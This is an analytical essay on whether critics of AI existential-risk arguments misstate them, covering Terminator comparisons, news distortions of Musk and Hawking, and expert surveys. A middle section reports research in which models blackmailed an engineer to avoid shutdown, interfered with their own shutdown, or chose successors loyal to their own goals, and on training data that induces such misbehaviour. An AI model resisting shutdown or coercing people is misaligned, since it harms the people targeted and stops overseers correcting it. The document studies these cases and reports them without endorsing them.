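Proponents usually deny that their concern resembles the films. In a 2021 podcast with the writer Matthew Yglesias, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that AI risk does not look much like *The Terminator*, and ridiculed stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". The podcaster Sam Harris, interviewing Yudkowsky in 2018, called the Terminator scenario of spontaneously malicious robots a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky agreed, and complained about journalists who illustrate every article with a picture of the Terminator.

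skluug replies that there is no such hatred in the films. Skynet, the military computer that starts the war, "saw all people as a threat" in the first film and decided to exterminate them. In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. That is the coffee robot's reasoning with nuclear missiles. HAL also turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it sees as a danger to the mission. Piper and Harris were therefore attacking a distorted version of the film, in much the way that proponents accuse skeptics of treating their argument.

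Yglesias, who writes Slow Boring, took up skluug's case and noticed a difference between the first two films. In the first, he takes Skynet to have been told to eliminate threats and to have decided that everyone is one, which would make it an example of Russell's badly specified objective. In the second, people really are a threat to Skynet, because they are about to switch it off. He also likes how the third film treats politics, with the heroes destroying the company building Skynet but only delaying it. He thinks military rivalry with Russia and China would make any such setback temporary in reality too.

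| | The films | The AI risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet attacks people because they threaten it | A system resists people because they could interfere with its goal |
| Off switch | The operators reach for it too late | People may fail to notice or correct a problem in time |
| Self-awareness | Skynet wakes up at 2:14 a.m. | Not required |
| Access to weapons | The military hands over its missiles | A system would have to be given power or acquire it |
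| Balance of power | People fight back and have a chance | The system may be far more capable than people |
| Androids and time travel | Most of the screen time | Absent |

The fourth row matters most to a skeptic. The screenwriters can put Skynet in charge of the missiles, but a proponent has to explain how a real system would get that kind of power. On the fifth, skluug suggests that the honest description might be "worse than Terminator", since the films never show a machine doing anything especially clever.

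The comparison also fits some proponents better than others. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described one catastrophe in which AI systems seek influence and another that is less like *The Terminator*. In a Vox article, Dylan Matthews used Christiano's work to argue that an AI disaster would not look like the film, and took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, including control of the military, and that this part of his account "really is more like Terminator".

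skluug suspects that proponents reject the comparison mainly because they don't want to sound silly, and thinks this is dishonest as well as unlikely to work. That seems a fair criticism of anyone who denies the resemblance and then describes a machine that fights its operators to stay on. But skluug goes too far in suggesting that people write such stories because AI really might turn on us. People also write a great many stories about ghosts. A writer needs a conflict, and an obedient computer doesn't provide one.

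### Films and public belief

LeCun's claim about conditioning is essentially about the public, and surveys support it only indirectly. *"Scary Robots"* (2019), by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, surveyed a representative sample of the British public about eight common stories about AI. Of the respondents, 42 percent could give a plausible definition of AI and 25 percent thought it meant robots. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Only two of the eight stories, one about AI making life easier and one about AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern.

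The confusion with robots is what you would expect if people had learned about AI from films, but toys, factories and news reports feature robots too, and a single survey can't separate these influences. Films also can't easily explain why 42 percent of 119 chief executives said in a 2023 Yale survey that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Taylor reports that result alongside warnings from several prominent AI researchers, which the executives may well have heard. To test LeCun's claim properly, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar people who have and haven't seen such films, or measure people's beliefs before and after they watch one.

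### Fiction in training data

Language models learn from text, and much of that text is fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a finding in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Only some of those books can have been about AI. But in 2025 Alex Turner, who had also led the work on power-seeking theorems, proposed in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that models might learn to misbehave from text that predicts they will. He thought it would be a "dark irony" if people's warnings about evil AI helped to produce it. *Are misaligned LLMs acting out sci-fi stories* makes a similar suggestion about the many stories, from *Frankenstein* onward, in which a creation turns on its maker.

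Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data. For one model, the team filtered out most text about AI, along with text about menacing nonhuman characters such as HAL. For others, they added artificial documents, about 1 percent of the training text, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. They then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible answers. In one, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own.

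The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| What the model read about AI | Before assistant training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The usual mixture | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Very little | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Extra bad behavior, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Extra bad behavior, only at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Extra good behavior, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |

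Documents about badly behaved AI did make the models worse at first. The rise from 44.7 to 50.8 percent is not very impressive, because a model that guessed would score 50. It also disappeared on a second set of questions, for which the team had written no matching documents. When the documents came at the end of training, the effect was much larger and held up on the second set, where the rate rose from 40 to 68 percent.

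After assistant training, the model trained on text about bad behavior throughout its earlier training surprisingly behaved better than the one trained on the usual mixture. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. If so, removing every depiction of a hostile robot from the training data could be a mistake. The models given the extra documents only at the end of their earlier training still behaved worse than normal.

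None of this isolates the effect of films or novels. The added documents mixed science fiction and film plots with imitation research papers, news articles and lectures, and the filter removed both stories and nonfiction about AI. The models only chose between written answers, and the team could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

Anthropic has nevertheless blamed fiction, at least in part, for blackmail by its own models. In tests published in 2025, models including Claude 4 were told in an invented scenario that they would be shut down, and some blackmailed an engineer to prevent it. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company attributing this primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." Leistner (2026) reported much the same explanation in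 *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*.

The technical account is more cautious. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly blame gaps in safety training, which was almost entirely ordinary chat and did not cover models acting on their own with software tools. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, gives the same explanation. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI from before its safety training, which it "most likely learned" from science fiction. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account but does not show that the expectations came from fiction.

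Their other evidence is that training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. But the success of this training doesn't necessarily mean that hostile stories caused the blackmail. Training Claude to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, with no stories at all, almost eliminated the misbehavior in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues report no experiment in which they added or removed hostile stories, which would directly test the claim in the headlines.

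If the claim is right, it does little to support the argument that concern about AI comes from films. Even if a model blackmails an engineer because it has read about HAL, the blackmail is real and its makers didn't intend it. Skeptics can take more comfort from how readily the problem responded to better training.

Stories about hostile AI may not be the ones that most affect how a model behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was below 1 percent.

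The same researchers then gave each kind of character a different odd habit, to see which ones a model would copy. When they trained Kimi-K2.6 on equal numbers of helpful and dismissive characters, it picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 percent. If this holds for fictional machines too, which the experiments did not test, a model would be more likely to copy a courteous computer like HAL than a Terminator. The experiments also used small, repetitive sets of stories, added after the models' main training, and a single film plot among billions of documents may have no measurable effect.

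Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes several remedies, including labeling bad examples during training so that a model learns to recognize them, and filling the internet with stories about benevolent AI. One organization received $5,000 to explore the second idea through an "AI fiction publishing house". The evidence that such stories help is mixed. Tice and colleagues tried classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these helped far less than plain documents about AI systems facing the dilemmas in the test. The stories that worked for Kutasov and colleagues explained why the AI made its choices, and many were about everyday situations such as a difficult conversation.

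## Do popularizers and advocates make the same distortions?

Popularizers often make the same distortions, and some prominent advocates have chosen words that encourage them. News reports had linked warnings about AI with machines that enslave people, machines that grow unchecked and the plot of *The Terminator* by the end of 2014, more than a year before LeCun wrote his Facebook post about malevolent machines. In most of the cases below, the advocate's full remark is closer to the AI risk argument than the report of it. That difference determines whether a skeptic who attacks the claim is attacking a straw man or a weak man.

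### Malice and ambition

In October 2014, someone at an MIT symposium asked Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, whether he planned to enter the field of AI. He answered that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, that he increasingly favored some regulatory oversight, and that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He then described the man in such stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. "Doesn't work out," he said, and the audience laughed. These lines, which appear in the transcripts in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* and Salon's *We're summoning the demon* (2014), are about failing to control the demon. Without them, the comparison sounds like the belief that AI will wish people harm, which Muehlhauser said he had never met in anyone.

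Musk's joke about the man with the holy water is about misplaced confidence in our ability to control something, which is close to premise 4. The point doesn't depend on the demon's motives, and he could have made it about a man who keeps a tiger. But because he chose a demon, listeners could easily come away thinking of an evil machine.

*Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014), published in TIME, accurately reported the remark as a warning about technology that could "spin out of its inventors' control". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* was hardly hostile, since it begins by describing Musk as the man many expect to lead us to a utopian future. Yet it says the oversight he proposed was meant "to prevent the machines from enslaving humanity", although neither transcript of his answer mentions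 slavery.

Stephen Hawking made his best-known remark about AI drives in a 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprinted it for the Future of Life Institute, which Hawking advised. A biologist had raised much the same evolutionary objection as Pinker, Zador and LeCun. Hawking agreed that people should avoid anthropomorphizing, but wrote in the same answer that an extremely intelligent AI "will probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources".

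A reader who stops there would picture an ambitious machine. The rest of the sentence explains that survival and resources would help the AI achieve whatever other goal it has, which is a fair summary of instrumental convergence. Hawking took the idea from Omohundro, along with the word "drive", which Bostrom avoids.

Vice's more recent article *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* describes James Cameron's films as assuming that an AI will "become self-aware and decide to hoard the Earth for itself," and argues that the films are wrong. But the article later introduces the same distortion itself. After describing tests in which some models interfered with their own shutdown, it concludes that a language model "doesn't want to die", at least until it has solved the problem it was working on. The first half of that sentence gives the model a fear of death. The second half makes the model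 like Russell's coffee robot, which resists shutdown only to finish its task, and a skeptic could quote either half.

### Unstoppable machines and film plots

Hawking's most famous warning came in December 2014, when the BBC asked him about an upgrade to the software he used to speak. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said primitive AI had already proved very useful, but full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it "would take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster, and people "couldn't compete, and would be superseded."

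This does suggest a machine that nobody can stop. Hawking moved from "could" to "would" and didn't mention anyone trying to intervene. Premise 4 claims less, and Hawking was more careful the following year. He wrote on Reddit that human-level AI was likely to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that people should start researching how to make it beneficial now rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on." He evidently believed that people could affect the outcome, at least if they started early.

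Zipkin, in *Stephen Hawking*, wrote in Entrepreneur that the AI could go on redesigning itself "unchecked". That could mean that nobody checks the machine or that nobody can, and the machine is unstoppable only if nobody can. Musk's "Doesn't work out" is blunter than anything Hawking said, since control always fails in Musk's story. But Musk had just asked for regulators, who would be of little use if control were impossible. Other popular accounts don't imply that control is impossible. BBN Times' *How to Explain the Future of Artificial Intelligence using only Sci-Fi films* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark wants safeguards, safety nets and "very big 'off-switches'".

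In June 2014, Musk told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on them, because the outcome might be dangerous. Without much prompting, he said, "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator" (quoted in Fortune, 2017). Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, wrote up the interview under the headline "I'm Afraid of a 'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe", which presents a passing comparison as an admission of fear. One of the interviewers also asked Musk whether he wanted the technology "used for good and not Terminator-like evil". According to the transcript in Pacific Standard's *Should We Be Worried About Artificial Intelligence, Um, Turning on Us?*, he said "Yeah" and then started to explain that the people in the film had not expected what happened, so he accepted the interviewer's word "evil" but turned at once to unintended consequences.

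In other cases the reporter introduced the film. Hawking mentioned no films in his quoted remarks to the BBC, but Rappler compared his scenario to the *Terminator* movies, and Zipkin added, "Remember Skynet from the Terminator movies? Not cool." The Daily Dot ended its report of the demon remark with a joke about contacting Skynet. When Musk tweeted in 2017 that he hoped "to avoid AI becoming other", Fortune explained "other" as something like Skynet. At MIT, a questioner brought up HAL 9000, and Musk replied that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" compared with the real thing.

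These additions are less misleading than the one about slavery, since Skynet does resemble the AI risk argument in some ways. But they make it easier to believe that the worry came from films. Rappler's article on Hawking's warning mentions the Terminator in its second paragraph, and a reader could hardly know that the reference was not Hawking's.

### What researchers have counted

A handful of articles can show that a distortion exists, but not how common it is. Researchers have analyzed news coverage of AI on a large scale, though mostly to find out what it was about and how positive it was.

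*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. It found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI and looked for four recurring themes, or frames. The "Killer Robots" frame occurred 480 times, or in about four of every thousand articles on AI. Its share of coverage peaked in 2015, when activists were campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons, and by 2020 the frame was the least common of the four.

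The name is misleading here because Imbrie and colleagues used it for weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision. A report about such weapons may be accurate, but it isn't about the AI risk argument. Their search terms did include "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", so some of the 480 articles are probably about AI in general. But a keyword search can't show whether the writer stated the argument correctly or was making fun of it.

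Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, come closer to measuring distortion. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Software labeled 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation each described, such as a warning or a risk. Two people also classified 400 of the sentences about danger by hand. Where the table gives two figures, they come from these two people.

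| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with any language of danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a very broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13% and 16% | 28% and 30.5% |
| Sentences in which AI thinks, speaks or the like | 3.22% | 2.33% |
| Articles that mention artificial general intelligence | 1.9% | 1.9% |

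The first two rows show that the tone became more alarming. Much of the change came from stories about fraud, abuse and cheating in exams, which are real problems but have little to do with loss of control. The third row is more directly relevant to distortion. An article that warns of "AI risks" without explaining them contains nothing false, but readers have to guess what the danger is, and some will imagine the one they know from films.

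The fourth row is the closest anyone has come to measuring how often the news describes machines as human-like, and the rate fell. But the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011 because there was much more news about AI, so an ordinary reader would have met them more often. They were mostly harmless. More than a fifth of the earlier ones repeated a single cliché, that AI "thinks" a celebrity will look a certain way at 60. The two readers gave the same classification to only 65 percent of the earlier sentences they checked and 59.5 percent of the later ones, partly because one was a computer scientist, who saw ordinary technical terms where the other, a social scientist, saw descriptions of a machine with a mind. Anyone who tried to count misstatements of the AI risk argument would probably find similar disagreement over what to count.

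*How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen's review of research for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, found that coverage tends to be favorable to AI, although computer scientists often complain that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60 percent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33 percent of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A separate review of 30 studies found that most coverage was positive. Much of this work predates ChatGPT, and all of it concerns tone and sourcing, which don't show whether an article describes the AI risk argument accurately.

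The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* studied *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* and *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. It found that all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. These findings too are mainly about tone, except that presenting advanced AI as bound to arrive encourages readers to drop the "if" from Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, as Reason's reviewer did.

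The largest of these projects is Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. Their software grouped words that appear in similar contexts, and the researchers then labeled each group. On Twitter, the words closest to the label "Existential Risk" included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out", and those closest to "Sci-fi Movies" included "robocop" and "terminator". In the newspapers, a group labeled "X-risk Campaigns" contained both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", which suggests that journalists discuss the two subjects in similar language but doesn't show that they confuse them. Measuring distortion would require comparing a sample of news accounts with what proponents wrote, which none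 of these researchers did.

### How the distortions get in

On Reddit, a teacher complained to Hawking that the media often presented his and Musk's views as a belief in "evil AI", and that students who had read the reports argued with him in class. Hawking agreed that "media often misrepresent what is actually said."

Some of the distortion comes from headlines. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Hawking and Musk among others, that recommended research to keep AI systems "robust and beneficial". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* found the letter remarkably even-handed, but complained about the headlines that CNET and the BBC had put on it, calling the BBC's a "falsehood". In ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, the line under the headline had the signatories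 asking for "society-friendly robots". Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* introduced the concerns of Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates with an account of self-driving cars, drones and walking robots. A robot is much easier to put in a headline than a badly specified objective. Headlines on the other side can exaggerate too, as Popular Science's did with "tricked", a strong word for readers who had believed the BBC.

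Pictures may distort the argument as much as words do. The Future of Life Institute says that articles about Hawking's warnings typically come with a picture of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon, and Nielsen acknowledges that some use a still from a *Terminator* film. Neither gives a count, so "typically" is an impression. But an armed robot suggests a body and hostile intent, and the AI risk argument doesn't depend on either. A careful article may not correct that suggestion, particularly for people who read only the headline.

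Shortening a message also leaves things out. One of the people Anthis and colleagues interviewed, who worked in AI, told her family simply that she sells data and gets money for it. The researchers suggest that warnings get shortened in the same way. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can become "Superintelligence is coming", which may excite investors more than it worries them. They present this as a plausible mechanism but did not measure it. It fits the quotations above, which usually lost the part that made the claim reasonable. Hawking's claim about a drive to survive depends on the clause about goals, and Musk's demon comparison depends on the man with the holy water. TechRadar later reprinted Musk's remark as a "quote of the day", keeping the man but leaving out the call for oversight that came just before the remark.

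Reporters also prefer vivid and famous speakers. Kedmey, Salon, The Daily Dot and Digital Trends all put "summoning the demon" in their headlines, and none of the headlines mentions regulation, the only thing Musk had proposed. Imbrie and colleagues found that articles using their four frames named political leaders and technology executives more often than academics, and that the Killer Robots articles named Musk more often than anyone else. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the language of warning became about three times as common, relative to other language, after ChatGPT's launch, and a story about a warning depends heavily on who gave it and how they put it. Most readers therefore don't hear the AI risk argument from the people who state it most carefully.

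### Weak man or straw man?

A skeptic who attacks something foolish that an advocate actually said is answering a real opponent. The conclusions the skeptic can fairly draw depend on whose view it was and how much the attack is supposed to refute.

| Claim under attack | Skeptic attributes it to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control of AI "doesn't work out" | Musk | Fair criticism, if it mentions that he also wanted oversight |
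| Control of AI "doesn't work out" | The AI risk argument at its best | Weak man |
| Machines will enslave humanity | Musk, for his MIT answer | Straw man |
| Machines will enslave humanity | Digital Trends | Fair criticism of the report |
| AI will behave like Skynet | Hawking, for his BBC interview | Straw man |

A skeptic who gets the third or fifth row wrong may have trusted a newspaper in good faith. The claim is still a straw man, since Musk and Hawking did not make it on those occasions, but the reporter deserves much of the blame. Proponents would also be wrong to accuse such a skeptic of inventing the claim.

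The Future of Life Institute lists the fear of evil machines as a myth, yet BBN Times names Musk and Hawking among the prominent people who lent the institute their prestige. Proponents who want the attention Musk's name brings also draw attention to his remark about summoning a demon, and they are in a poor position to protest that no serious person talks that way. Reprinting Hawking's correction, as Tegmark did, is a better response than denying that the problem exists.

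Popularizers and skeptics use the distortion for different purposes. A skeptic uses a straw man to try to refute the argument, while a reporter adds Skynet to make a story livelier. Some of these exaggerations may even help, like the music teacher's remark about the tortured cat. Skynet at least points readers to a real part of the argument, resistance to being switched off, but the enslaving machines suggest a motive that the argument doesn't contain. Many readers will sensibly reject that motive and may then think they have answered Musk's warning, which was about people who are too sure that they can stay in control.

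## How often do skeptics misstate the argument?

No published study appears to have counted how often skeptics misstate the argument. The large studies of news coverage mostly measured its subjects and tone. The closest evidence comes from a set of interviews, one survey and two lists of objections, and most of it shows which rebuttals people accept rather than whether they describe the other side correctly.

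Philosophical work on the skeptics' case has similar limits. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes three counterarguments "which we believe to be the most popular", so their popularity is an informed guess. It deliberately attributes them to nobody and calls them plausible reconstructions. This avoids misrepresenting any particular person, but readers can't check whether anyone holds each argument in full. *Why They Disagree* (2025) does name people. It breaks Andreessen's case into numbered premises, including that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof and that proponents contradict themselves by imagining an AI that could destroy the world yet be derailed by a mere bug. Someone who applied this method to a few hundred articles, and compared the results with what proponents wrote, could count how often skeptics misstate the argument.

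### Interviews with AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two major AI conferences. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to current opinion. They are still useful because Gates presented the argument to the researchers and recorded their objections.

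For premise 2, Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximize profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects, and explained that researchers find it hard to express such goals mathematically. Gates asked interviewees what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous. For premise 3, Gates asked about the claim that such systems would have a reason to stop people from switching them off or restricting them, and that this is also dangerous. Both are fair summaries that don't mention hatred, ambition or robots.

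Of the 95 researchers who responded on premise 2, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 40 never did. But 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 called it both. Counting anyone who ever called it invalid as an opponent would have changed the result from 55 to 40 in favor to 58 to 37 against.

The most common objections did not misstate the argument. Some researchers expected the normal course of AI development to solve alignment, or expected testing to catch problems before release. Others said that people have alignment problems too, or that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned. Opinion was also divided about the incentive to avoid being shut off. The two leading objections were that designers would choose objectives that don't create such an incentive, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. LeCun had given Russell much the same replies in 2019. These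 replies directly deny premises 2 and 4, so proponents have to answer them and can't call them straw men. Seventeen people said they were more concerned about misuse, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

This is encouraging evidence about skeptical researchers, but unlike most columnists, they had just heard Gates explain the argument. Anyone who arrived thinking the worry was about killer robots would have heard a better version before objecting. Many probably needed the explanation, because only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, although 76 percent had heard of AI safety in some form. The interviews therefore show how researchers respond to the real argument, but not how often they would have misdescribed it unprompted. Researchers who had heard of AI alignment were only somewhat more likely to agree with the argument, and thirty of those who found it valid had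 never heard of AI alignment.

The figures are also rough. Gates sometimes skipped questions after judging that a person wasn't interested. One assistant tagged most of the transcripts, knowing whose answers they were, and no second reader checked every tag. The team calls the tagging "somewhat haphazard". One of the most common tags, for the view that normal development will solve the problem, covered a very mixed group of answers, some of which may have been weaker than the label suggests.

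### A survey of 111 experts

The interviews became the raw material for a survey. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts, and rewrote the leading ones as nine statements. The 111 respondents were mostly academics, and all had some graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated each statement from strong disagreement to strong agreement. These six are the most relevant:

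| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals or drives | 37% |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will "spontaneously emerge" in advanced AI | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

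The first two statements closely resemble rebuttals from earlier sections, so roughly a third of these experts accept each rebuttal. But someone can accept a rebuttal without misstating the argument it answers. An engineer who thinks we can always turn AI off is denying premise 4, and may know what proponents say about it. Detecting a straw man in a survey would require asking respondents what they think proponents believe.

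One optional question came closer by asking for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate people "like many movies". Another complained that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models. These answers suggest that some experts have encountered caricatures of the argument and recognize them as such. However, Field published only a selection of the answers, and the respondents didn't say who holds the misconceptions.

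The fifth statement misstates the AI risk argument. Russell and Bostrom argue that a machine would seek survival as a means to its goal, not because a survival drive emerges spontaneously. A careful proponent could therefore reject the statement, while someone who expects machines to develop an animal instinct could accept it. The 51 percent figure therefore doesn't measure support for instrumental convergence. Field made this mistake despite being plainly worried about AI risk and trying to word the statements neutrally, which shows how easy it is to make.

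Another figure in the survey needs correcting. Its abstract says that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the results give a different picture:

| Familiarity with instrumental convergence | Share |
|---|---|
| Know it well or know a fair amount | 21% |
| Know a little (the remainder) | 16% |
| Only heard of it, or never heard of it | 63% |

At least 37 percent had therefore heard of it, and the true share is higher if anyone in the last row had heard the name and nothing more. The 63 percent in that row is less damning than it seems, because people can use an idea for years without knowing what specialists call it. On the same scale, 43 percent had no more than heard of empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning.

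Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only -0.23, which means familiarity accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15 percent of those familiar with it agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

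Even that gap doesn't show that learning the literature changes minds. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship. Apparently only seven of them rated the statements, since their average scores are all exact sevenths.

A small experiment in the survey tested the idea more directly. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned passages: Russell's explanation of misalignment, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. If skeptical experts had mainly been rejecting a distorted version of the argument, Russell's passage should have changed their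 answers. Readers found it the most convincing of the four, but opinions shifted only slightly after any of them, and the shifts could have been chance. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. One short excerpt is also a weak test of a literature that runs to several books.

Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 percent responded. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to respond, which would make skeptical views look rarer than they are. Neither Field nor Gates questioned the general public, whose reasons for not worrying may be different. A poll about those reasons would be most informative if it let people answer in their own words, because someone who ticks "AI can be switched off" on a list may never have thought of it before.

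### Lists of objections

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, tried to collect every objection that skeptics make, and sorted 35 of them into six groups in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). The objections include the claims that we can always turn AI off, that only a conscious machine could be dangerous, and that a desire for self-preservation has to be programmed in. They also include many serious ones, such as the lack of any obvious path from current AI to human-level AI.

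He has a separate category, "Skeptics of Strawman", for people who may have read some of the literature but have misunderstood it or seen only its weaker arguments, and so feel justified in dismissing the risk. This plausibly describes some people, but he doesn't name any or say how many there are. His example of a straw man objection is a remark that it is "ludicrous" to think AI systems would "wake up and take over the world". He leaves such objections for future work, along with the claim that AI risk is science fiction.

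Yampolskiy's list can't show how common an objection is, because each one appears once however many people make it. Thirteen of the 35 objections are technical and only five are about priorities, but that partly reflects how finely he divided them. He calls "just turn it off" a very common argument but doesn't give a number.

Yampolskiy's own views also affect how he classifies skeptics. Field cites him as putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent. He compares some skeptics to climate change deniers, and writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. On that assumption, almost any well-read skeptic must have misunderstood something, which makes it very easy to count skeptics as attacking straw men. He also dismisses several objections as too weak to describe and gives only their names, such as "Emus" and "Einstein's Cat". Readers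 can't tell from the names whether the objections are weak, and proponents make the same complaint about skeptics who laugh at the paperclip example.

The sequel, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), has the same problem. It classifies objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so it treats each one as a mistake before weighing it. One category, "Crux of Time Illusion", contains the view that advanced AI is too far off to worry about, which 42% of Field's experts held. That view may be wrong, but it is a judgment about premise 1 and doesn't misrepresent the argument.

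The 2021 list is more useful as a collection of quotations. In a Facebook post that Yampolskiy reproduces, LeCun writes that "some have said" drives for control will "spontaneously appear as sub-goals" of whatever objective we give a machine. That is accurate, and the words "as sub-goals" supply what Field's statement lacks. LeCun then describes a robot that "will destroy everything on its path to get you coffee", which exaggerates Russell's example, where the robot only disables its off switch. His rebuttal is again that such capable engineers would not omit obvious safeguards. This applies equally to the milder claim, because it doesn't depend on how much the robot destroys. By the three-part test, LeCun names nobody and overstates the claim somewhat, but he answers the real one.

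### Fourteen articles from September and October 2026

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Dozens of news programs and websites covered the story, and many writers replied that the danger was nonexistent or greatly exaggerated. We can use their replies to test the impression that skeptics now mostly question the AI industry's motives, point to a lack of evidence, or object that the topic distracts from present harms, and seldom rely on the four straw men.

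Most of the sample comes from two news searches worded as neutrally as possible, "AI extinction fears are overblown" and "AI will not destroy humanity", for articles published since September 1. They returned 18 pages, of which eleven were dismissive or doubtful articles in English. Most of the others were news reports or did not dismiss the risk. A third search, using the words "hype" and "distraction", added three articles, and two more came from recommendations. Those five tilt the sample toward the objections to be expected if the impression is right. The latest article is from October 23, so November is missing.

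The three-part test was applied to 14 of the 16 articles, and the other two were classified by their headlines alone. For most articles, the coding is based only on the opening passages, so it could miss a straw man later in the text. No second reader checked the coding or Gates's tagging. The results are therefore illustrative and don't measure how often skeptics misstate the argument.

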